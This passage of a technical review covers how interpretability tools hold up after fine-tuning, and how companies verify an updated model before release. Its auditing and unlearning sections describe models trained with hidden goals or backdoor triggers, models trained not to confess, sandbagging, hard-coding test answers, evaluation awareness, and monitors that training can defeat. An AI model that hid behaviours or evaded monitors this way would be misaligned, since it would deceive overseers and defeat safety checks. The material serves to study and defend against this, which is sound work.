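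The information had mostly survived. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 of the cases, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the old probes without using labels. He ran both models on the same prompts, fitted a matrix A that maps the new activations h back to the old ones, and gave the old probe Ah instead of h. In a smaller set of tests, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The criterion was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought the probe above 0.70, but the personal-information probes returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

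A map from the fine-tuned model's activations back to the base model's can only restore distinctions that the base model made. It will tend to discard anything the fine-tuned model has newly learned to represent, because nothing in the base model's activations corresponds to it. A probe repaired with this map therefore works well for monitoring the old property but is poorly suited to finding a new pathway.

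### Whether old dictionaries transfer

SAEs transfer much better to some fine-tuned models than to others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tests base-model SAEs on versions of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics and Gemma-2b fine-tuned for Python. The average cosine similarity between activations before and after training was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. The SAE still worked reasonably well on the Mistral model but much worse on the Gemma one. The Gemma model had also been instruction-tuned, so its comparison spans two stages of training. Kissane and colleagues found earlier that a little further training can restore an SAE that has stopped working on a chat model.

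SAEs seem to transfer more easily to compressed models. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the attention and MLP weights in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. The original models' SAEs worked about as well on the pruned models as SAEs trained from scratch on the pruned models.

However, individual latents can be damaged even when overall performance stays good. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B to fewer bits and compared each latent's activity before and after on the same 500,000 tokens. A latent survived if the correlation was above 0.9. At 8 bits, 99% survived, at 7 bits 81%, and at 6 bits 51%, yet the model's prediction error improved slightly at 7 bits. Most of the latents that failed were blurred rather than lost. Latents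 with low peak activations were the most fragile. At 6 bits, only 5% of the lowest quarter survived, compared with 92% of the highest.

This may explain why quantisation hardly affected the probes, since a probe for harmful requests probably relies on a strong signal. Quantisation also gives a useful baseline, because rounding the weights noticeably changed an old dictionary's output even though the model learned nothing new.

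### Does a change in the dictionary mean a change in the model?

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools, and then passed activations from before and after fine-tuning through SAEs made for the original model. The direction of the raw activations barely changed, with cosine similarities of at least 0.96 at all three layers tested. The SAE latent activations changed much more, and their similarity fell to 0.557 at layer 22 of the logical-inference model.

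Chopra argues that any change in the frozen SAE's output reflects a shift in the model's representations. This is true in the narrow sense that a fixed function's output changes only if its input does. But it doesn't show that the shift was large, or that the latents that changed are the features that training changed.

One reason is that activations often share a large component. Suppose an activation is 10m + a before training and 10m + b afterwards, where m, a and b are perpendicular and have length 1. The cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. These SAEs subtract a constant vector before encoding. If that constant is 10m, only a and b remain, and their similarity is 0. Both figures describe the same change, so a gap between them is not in itself evidence of hidden rewriting.

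The SAEs also have thresholds. If a latent's threshold is 1 and its input falls from 1.01 to 0.99, its output falls from 1.01 to 0. A good control would move the original activations in random directions, by the same distance that training moved them, and run the results through the SAE. If the similarity fell nearly as much as it did after training, most of the drop would come from the SAE's sensitivity.

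Chopra's more specific findings rest on small counts. The method selects ten features for each direction of change that it flags as unusual. Chopra concludes that safety behaviour forms unusually early in the network because safety training disrupted 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but these counts represent only three unusual directions and one, respectively. Similarly, Chopra reports that code features made up 40% of those disrupted at layer 22 by training on logical inference, which is four features out of ten. The selected features are candidates to patch or steer in both models.

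### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Lists of attention heads also go out of date. Some induction heads appeared and later disappeared during pre-training, and a name-tracking circuit in OLMo-2 lost most of its measured necessity during the short final stage of training. A training method that disturbs old circuits less might therefore be useful.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on science questions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. To find a circuit, they learned a mask over the attention heads. Each head's mask value m, between 0 and 1, blends its activations from two prompts:

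(1 − m) × (activation on the original prompt) + m × (activation on the altered prompt)

The mask is trained to switch the model to the altered prompt's answer while using few heads, and the heads it selects are the circuit. The search was run separately for each model.

| Model | Heads in circuit | Share of the original circuit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 of 576 | – |
| After SFT | About 265 | 52% |
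| After reinforcement learning | About 296 | 68% |

The reinforcement learning model learned the new task more slowly than the SFT model but also kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its output probabilities had moved further from the original model's. Small changes in output probabilities are therefore an unreliable sign that the internals are intact.

These circuits are so large that they would overlap substantially by chance. A random set of 265 of the 576 heads would contain, on average, 46% of the original circuit. The SFT figure of 52% is only 6 points above that, and the reinforcement learning figure is about 17 points above. The difference between the two methods remains, but "52% preserved" overstates the SFT result. Repeating the mask search on the unchanged model would show how much of the loss of heads comes from the search itself.

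The cause is also unclear. According to the methods section, reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so it may have restored old heads rather than protected them. The researchers traced circuits for chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, but measured forgetting in common sense, factual accuracy and other abilities. The study covers one model and leaves out the MLP layers. Its results are a good reason to recheck a circuit after SFT, but reinforcement learning does not guarantee that an old circuit still works.

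### When the way of generating text changes

An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning it generates one token at a time and each position can use only the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks, fills them in over several steps, and can use the text on both sides of each blank. Engineers can convert an autoregressive model into a diffusion model by training it further, which takes less compute than training one from scratch.

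*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) traced the internal changes in two such conversions, Qwen2.5-7B to Dream and LLaMA-2-7B to DiffuLLaMA. Two of the tasks, name tracking and naming a later year than the one given, depend mainly on earlier text. The other two, Countdown and infilling, depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model must combine the given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 6 and 8. In infilling, it must supply a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

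For each task, the researchers used 500 examples that both models got right and kept the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. They calculated the overlap between the two sets and the average depth of the computation,

Σ ℓAₗ / Σ Aₗ

where Aₗ is the total score of the components in layer ℓ. If layer 5 has a score of 3 and layer 15 a score of 1, the average depth is 7.5.

| Task | Qwen to Dream: overlap | Average layer | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA: overlap | Average layer |
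|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name tracking | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion keeps old pathways where they still suit the task and reorganises them where the answer depends on the whole sequence. Name tracking and Countdown support this best. An overlap of 0.193 means that about 324 of the 1,000 edges were the same. Removing the shared edges cut accuracy on name tracking to 28%, while removing as many of the others left it at 92%. In Countdown, Qwen and Dream had only about 16 edges in common. Ablating selected parts of layers 2 to 8 in the diffusion model reduced its accuracy from 91% to 35%, compared with 89% for the controls. (The items must have been fairly easy, since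 neither diffusion model solved even half of the full set.)

The other tasks fit the pattern less well. For Qwen and Dream, infilling had a higher overlap than name tracking, so overlap alone doesn't separate the two kinds of task. The infilling result also depends heavily on the number of filling-in steps, which should matter little. Dream's average layer was 3.8 with three steps in the main experiment, but 10.6 with two steps and 10.7 with four in a separate check. In that check, the average moved only about 3 layers earlier, less than for the later-year task. Overlap also depends on how the prompts are altered. Swapping the names in a different way doubled the overlap for name tracking from 0.193 to 0.390.

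Individual components also became less specialised. In Qwen, a few heads strongly promoted people's names in the name-tracking task, whereas in Dream the evidence was spread over more components. A monitor that tracks one head would probably work poorly after such a conversion, even on a task whose circuit partly survived.

### Comparing models without matching parts

Kong and colleagues could still compare edges because each converted model kept its parent's layers and heads. For models with different layouts, an investigator can compare how each one organises the same inputs. The method uses a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and describes a new text by the angle between its activation and each anchor's:

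rᵢ = arccos( h·aᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖) )

With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. Rotating or doubling all of a model's activations leaves these angles unchanged. In the earlier example, a probe that used angles would still work after both changes, as long as training moved the anchors in the same way as everything else.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, joined the activations from all layers before calculating the angles, so they didn't have to decide which layers correspond. They trained probes on one model's angles and applied them unchanged to another's. One task was to predict from the first 128 tokens of an answer whether the model would solve a mathematics problem. A transferred probe had an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.818 for one trained on the target model.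 Guessing gives 0.5, so the transferred probe kept 88% of the improvement over guessing (0.280/0.318). Ordinary probes swapped between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance on trivia and safety tasks, even though the two models' activations have the same length.

Transfer can fail with no outward sign. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the transferred mathematics probe had an AUC of 0.524, close to guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785, so the model had the information but organised it differently. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the model's separate experts may be responsible, though it differs from the other models in many ways. Transfer to models that did badly at the task was also unreliable.

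If a probe transfers, the two models arrange the relevant inputs in similar ways, though they may still use different circuits. A new feature may also leave the angles almost unchanged if none of the anchor texts activates it.

### Crosscoders for different architectures

A crosscoder goes further and identifies individual differences between two models. It works across architectures because a latent's direction in one model can have a different number of entries from its direction in the other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken) counters the crosscoder's bias towards shared features by dividing the dictionary in advance into latents for model A only, latents for model B only, and shared latents. An A-only latent cannot contribute to the reconstruction of B's activations, so training does not push it to become shared.

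A test of the design used artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to just one model. The design found more of those 102 than two earlier designs did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, but it usually produced more false positives.

In real models, nobody knows which latents are truly exclusive to one model, so a linear map was trained to translate one model's activations into the other's. A supposedly exclusive latent was used to steer its own model, the translated version was used to steer the other, and Claude rated how similar the effects were. More of the new design's exclusive latents had effects that the map couldn't reproduce in the other model. This is reasonable evidence, although a linear map can also fail because it translates activations poorly.

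Researchers comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B found a latent in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Steering this latent one way made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and steering it the other way made Qwen answer more truthfully. A Llama latent did something similar for American exceptionalism. In GPT-OSS-20B, they found a latent they had not known to look for, which controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering against it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text.

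"Exclusive" describes a direction rather than an idea, so Llama can discuss the Chinese Communist Party without having a direction that does what Qwen's does. Most of the latents in the exclusive groups did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The researchers fix the size of those groups beforehand, so the crosscoder fills them even if the models barely differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the crosscoder for screening, followed by steering and other tests. In their preliminary tests, it worked poorly for comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version, because it tended to produce mirrored pairs of features. The methods designed for small changes are better for that comparison.

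### The price of refitting

A new dictionary trained to replace one that no longer fits will differ from the old one even if the model hasn't changed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found the 30% match mentioned earlier between SAEs that differed only in their random seed, with about 131,000 latents each, on Llama 3 8B. Jiralerspong and Bricken's cross-architecture crosscoders also varied between runs. All five runs found the broad Communist Party latent, but only four found the American exceptionalism latent, and narrower latents, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in two or three.

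How often features recur across training runs depends on the model, the size of the dictionary and what counts as a match. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each, trained on one layer of GPT-2, agreed much better. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

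As a group, the features that failed to recur covered much the same region of activation space each time, so they were not just noise. Each SAE divided that region up differently, much as two people can choose different pairs of axes for the same sheet of paper. Comparing features one by one will therefore show a large change, while comparing the regions they cover will show little or none.

The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched those from the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Someone who refits a dictionary on a small sample may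 therefore get a low reconstruction error but an almost entirely different list of features.

Researchers can measure this variation and allow for it. If two dictionaries for the base model share 75% of their features, and a base dictionary and a fine-tuned one share 70%, most of the 30% mismatch probably comes from the SAEs rather than fine-tuning. Starting the new SAE from the old one's weights, as in stage-wise diffing, avoids much of the problem. Researchers can also pool features from several runs and keep those that recur, which in GPT-2 gave a more stable dictionary with almost no loss of accuracy. But the unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones, so this filter could easily discard a new feature that responds to a rare trigger.

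### Warning signs and responses

Reconstruction error is the easiest thing to check because it needs no labels. It is more useful when broken down by type of text, since a rise in the average from 10% to 10.5% could mean a slight increase everywhere or a jump to 60% on one text in a hundred. The isolated jump is more likely to indicate a new feature.

Probes need fresh labels, and labels for a probe that predicts the model's behaviour have to come from the updated model. A refusal probe will seem less accurate than it is if the labels record what the old model refused. The investigator should also check that steering with the old direction or ablating it still has the same effect. If the probe remains accurate but steering does nothing, the model still contains the information and probably uses it differently.

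| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The probe ranks examples well but the alarm rate has changed | Set a new threshold |
| The probe ranks examples badly, but a newly trained one works | Realign the activations or retrain the probe |
| The probe works but steering no longer does | Trace the later part of the pathway again |
| Reconstruction error has jumped on some kinds of text | Refit the dictionary from its old weights, with several seeds |
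| The old circuit fails in the new model, or the parts no longer correspond | Start again from behaviour on shared inputs |

Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning, even with a small adapter, and spot-checking them after quantisation. If there are too many to recheck at once, those most likely to fail can be checked first. Duan trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the update. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, using the model to choose them caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did.

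A refitted dictionary needs testing on its intended task, because low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee good performance there. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than SAEs for base models and used fewer latents at a time, but they were far worse at recognising AI-written text.

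## Verifying a changed system before relying on it

A company that has fine-tuned a model has to decide whether to release it without knowing everything that training changed. It only needs to find out whether training changed anything that users depend on. The company can start by writing down the claim that people will rely on and listing the changes that would make that claim false. It can then rerun the behavioural tests, recheck every monitor that reads the model's internals, and trace and test any changes it finds. Finally, it can approve the model, limit its use or reject it. The company should set the conditions for each decision before it sees any results.

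### The claim and what could break it

A usable safety claim specifies a behaviour, a rate and a range of inputs, because a claim like "the model is safe" is too vague to check. For example, a company might claim that when an adult describes an emergency in English, its medical model recommends urgent care at least 99% of the time. This also makes clear what the company hasn't promised, such as anything about questions in Spanish.

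Several changes could make this claim false. Training might have made the model worse at recognising emergencies. The model might still recognise them, but a weakened connection might stop this from affecting its answer. It might also have learned to reassure people, or acquired a trigger that switches the recommendation off. Each possibility needs a different check. For example, a probe can show whether the model still represents the emergency, and patching can show whether that information still influences the answer. If the company also relies on a monitor to catch bad answers, the monitor might have stopped working too.

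### Rerunning the tests and rechecking the monitors

Behavioural tests come first because they bear most directly on the claim. The company should give both versions the same prompts and check which answers changed as well as the overall scores. If each version fails 20 of 200 prompts, their accuracy is the same, but if the two sets of failures have no prompts in common, the update has broken 20 answers that used to be right.

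The company checks its monitors next because, as Duan found, even a small update can break a probe that worked on the old model. It has to repair or replace any monitor that fails, even if the model's answers look fine.

Tracing takes the longest. The investigator compares the new model with the last approved version, picks out the changes that could affect the claim, and intervenes on them. As a control, the company can fine-tune a placebo model from the same starting point with the same settings but on harmless data.

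### A proposed standard for explaining a change

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ten standards for explaining why a model's behaviour has shifted. An investigator should measure the original and changed models in the same way, locate the change in particular parts of the network, and show that it is related to the shift in behaviour. The finding should hold up with reworded prompts and new seeds, be specific to the training in question, pass causal tests, and give the developer something to act on. The investigator should also find out when the change appeared, keep records that link each claim to its data, and state which findings are only correlations.

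This was tested on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. A search for key phrases counted how often the model recommended urgent care in 93 emergencies. The placebo was a copy trained on correct medical advice.

| Model | Urgent care recommended |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% |
| Trained on harmful advice | 10.8% |
| Placebo | 36.6% |
| Harmful model with the original's layer-22 activations | 22.6% |
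| Harmful model with the original's layer-3 activations | 7.5% |
| Original with the harmful model's layer-22 activations | 10.8% |

The placebo model's rise was not statistically significant, and the placebo model did not fall as the harmful model did, so the harmful advice caused the fall rather than fine-tuning in general. Patching layer 22 restored 11 of the net 17 recommendations lost in training.

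The evidence about where the change happened is weaker. Patching layer 22 of the network's 24 shows only that much of the harmful change is in place by that point. The failed patch at layer 3 suggests that most of it arises later, which still leaves 19 layers where it could arise. Ciaperoni and colleagues acknowledge that patching the final layer would trivially reproduce the original's answers. Patching layer 22, only two layers earlier, is not much more informative. Patching the layers between 3 and 22 would narrow the range.

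Whether a repair looks complete also depends on the measure. When GPT-5.3 rated the answers for safety from 1 to 5, the average fell from 3.57 to 1.97 after training and rose to 3.73 with the patch. By that measure the repair was complete, although the model still recommended urgent care less often than it did before training. The company should choose a measure in advance that fits the claim it is making.

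A placebo can also overturn a finding. In a second experiment, the researchers used only the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B and added the words "but it's probably something serious" to each emergency. The added words made the original model recommend urgent care significantly more often but had little effect on the harmful model. A placebo trained on creative writing showed no significant increase either, so the harmful model's result is not good evidence of damage from the harmful advice.

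These standards differ from an approval procedure in two ways. First, they apply only once someone has measured a shift in behaviour (in this example, a change of more than 10 percentage points). A backdoor that the tests never trigger would not start the process, so a company should also look for internal changes when test scores are steady. Second, the standards are for explaining how a model changed, not for judging whether it is good enough. The original Qwen model recommended urgent care in only 29% of emergencies, so even fully undoing the damage would leave it far short of 99%.

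### What a clean result is worth

If a fault appears on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger occurs in one input in a million, 200,000 tests have an 18% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million tests. If users send the model 10 million requests a day, they will set off the trigger about ten times a day.

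This assumes the tests are a random sample of real use, so it doesn't apply to a password that only an attacker knows.

The same arithmetic sets a limit on what a perfect score can prove. If the model passes n tests without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. A perfect score on 93 emergencies would still allow a failure rate of about 3%. To support the claim of 99%, the company needs 299 emergencies without a single failure.

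Suppose it also tests its tracing method by planting 30 changes in copies of the model, and the method finds all 30. The formula gives 9.5%, so the method may still miss up to about one in ten changes of that kind, and the test doesn't measure how often it misses other kinds.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that if a model can tell it is being tested, an absence of failures is no longer strong evidence of robustness. It recommends training probes at the points in the network that determine the model's behaviour, to check whether the model distinguishes tests from real use there.

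Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but he adds that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). How much a failure tells us depends on how often the method finds misalignment when it is present, which blind trials can measure.

### Blind auditing trials

In a blind trial, auditors examine a model without knowing what its trainers have planted. The best-known example is a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues. According to Barez and colleagues, Marks's group fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, then had several teams try to discover it using different techniques. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and no team can repeat the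 exercise once it knows the answer.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a single team had to work out which of ten models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Access to the models' outputs was not enough. Sparse autoencoders and probes looked promising later, but only once the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, so they don't count this as strong evidence that the tools would have worked without that knowledge.

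Because auditors are in short supply, Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They were all then trained not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The auditor had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

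| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat plus writing the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best sets of tools, another language model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the auditor. Without those prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

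The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. They helped somewhat on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Average success on those models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the tools did slightly worse than chat alone. The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Success on those averaged 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

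The internal tools often found relevant evidence that the auditor failed to use. For example, one model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The evidence did help the auditor find another model's bias against AI regulation. The auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with SAEs, and 14 with activation oracles. Two of the output-only tools did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

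The auditor knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so the trial can't measure how often the auditor would report one in a model that has none. The internal tools also didn't compare the fine-tuned model with the model it came from.

Shone and Dunlap included that comparison in their own trial, which is described in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The trial used 68 LoRA adapters, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 without. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools.

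| Auditor's tools | Correct |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | 40% |
| Plus steering along the largest directions of the weight change | 61% |
| Plus readings from neurons | 75% |

One model had learned to bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor that had access to neuron readings still identified the behaviour all three times.

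The two trials seem to disagree about internal tools. Comparing a model with its base may account for much of the difference, but Claude Opus 5.5 is also a far stronger auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5. The trials also used different models and output-only tools. A company checking its own update has the earlier version, so its position is closer to the second trial. Both trials used planted behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's advantage in such games carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

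These rates allow a rough estimate of how often a model that passes an audit is still faulty. Suppose that 10% of updates contain a hidden fault, and that the audit wrongly flags 10% of sound models. If it finds 75% of faults, then out of 1,000 updates it will pass 25 faulty models and 810 sound ones, so 3% of the models it passes are faulty. If it finds only 22% of faults, as on the hardest models in *AuditBench*, it will pass 78 faulty models, and nearly 9% of the models it passes will be faulty, only slightly less than the 10% before the audit.

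### Knowledge that only seems to be gone

Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. The exact wording of the claim matters here because a model may fail to give an answer even though it still contains the knowledge.

In the second case study of the same November 2026 post, Shone and Dunlap tested public models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. In the usual test, where the model picks A, B, C or D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. As 凤凰网 reports, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. A model that had forgotten the subject would rank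 the right answer first about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more if the right answers tended to sound more plausible.

The methods seemed to hide the knowledge in two ways. Some worked like a backdoor: when the model read text about cybersecurity, signals added by the training disrupted its computation. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way. With two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the disruption was largely a shift of the activations in one direction. Removing that shift raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

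With four other methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR), the right answer seemed to form partway through the network, and then the layers near the output suppressed it. Neurons that respond to every kind of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and hundreds of times as active with TAR. In several of the models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place.

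Earlier work had reached a similar conclusion by testing models' answers without examining their internals. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its original level. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a Microsoft Research study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten facts, but researchers could still recover them by changing the questions and using strategic prompts. They succeeded in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

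The WMDP results are a good reason to reject the letter test as proof of removal. They don't prove that the models could still give dangerous help, because ranking four answers is much easier than planning an attack. They also don't show that the other nine models had lost the knowledge, since further training might bring it back.

Whether this matters depends on how the company releases the model. If users can reach it only through a website, suppressing the answers may be enough, as long as determined prompting doesn't bring them back. If anyone can download the weights, they can restore the neurons or retrain the model. The company would then have to show that the knowledge stays lost even after someone tries to recover it.

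### Approval, limited use or refusal

With the evidence in hand, the company can apply the conditions it set at the start.

| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Approve | The model meets the claim on fresh tests, the monitors work, and interventions on the relevant changes found no threat to the claim |
| Limited use | The model meets the claim only for some inputs, or a relevant change remains unexplained but a working safeguard outside the model covers the risk |
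| Refuse | The model misses the claim, a necessary monitor has failed, or an intervention has exposed a pathway that breaks the claim |

For the medical assistant, limited use might mean English only, with a nurse reading any answer about chest pain. Every update will cause some unexplained internal changes, so their presence alone is not a reason to refuse it. How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure could do. A company might reasonably release a recipe assistant on behavioural tests alone, but the same tests would be weak evidence for releasing a model that advises people in an emergency.

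The company should keep the previous version ready to restore and write down the conditions for restoring it. Approval covers only the exact model tested, so even a compressed copy needs a spot check. Developers or attackers can train a model in ways that defeat monitors of its activations, so the absence of warnings from a monitor shouldn't be the only reason for approving the model.

### What developers do

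Some developers already look inside their models before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares learned features from early and late in post-training. Many of the features with the largest increases in strength related to tests or suspicious content, which was a reason to doubt the model's good results on safety tests. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers then found a direction that reduced the model's awareness of being evaluated, and used it to see how the model behaved with less of it.

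The pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. They checked these findings with independent methods.

Developers have a growing need for such tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on translating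 activations into text. But Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so an approval procedure should use them alongside behavioural tests and outside safeguards, not in place of them.

A full account of a model's internals is also unlikely to arrive soon. Anthropic's team has shifted towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar shift earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

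### What the law requires after a change

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that new AI laws require developers to document the chain of causes behind a substantial change. The laws are less specific than this about what counts as evidence.

Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a system already on the market is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for what counts as one. The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents once they have established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. Providers can establish this link from the system's outputs, without tracing the pathway that produced them.

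Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This is a poor measure of risk, because a rank-1 adapter can contain a backdoor and training one takes a tiny fraction of that amount.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified one. Large developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They can use evidence from the model's internals, but the law doesn't specifically require it.

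The US rules on medical devices come closest to the procedure described here. A manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that uses AI, the manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve a plan in advance that describes the intended changes, how they will be made and tested, and their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. The required evidence is mainly about performance, so an updated device could pass even if nobody had examined what changed inside its network.

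Ciaperoni and colleagues suggest that their reports could support incident investigations and reviews of substantial modifications, but say the reports do not establish legal compliance.
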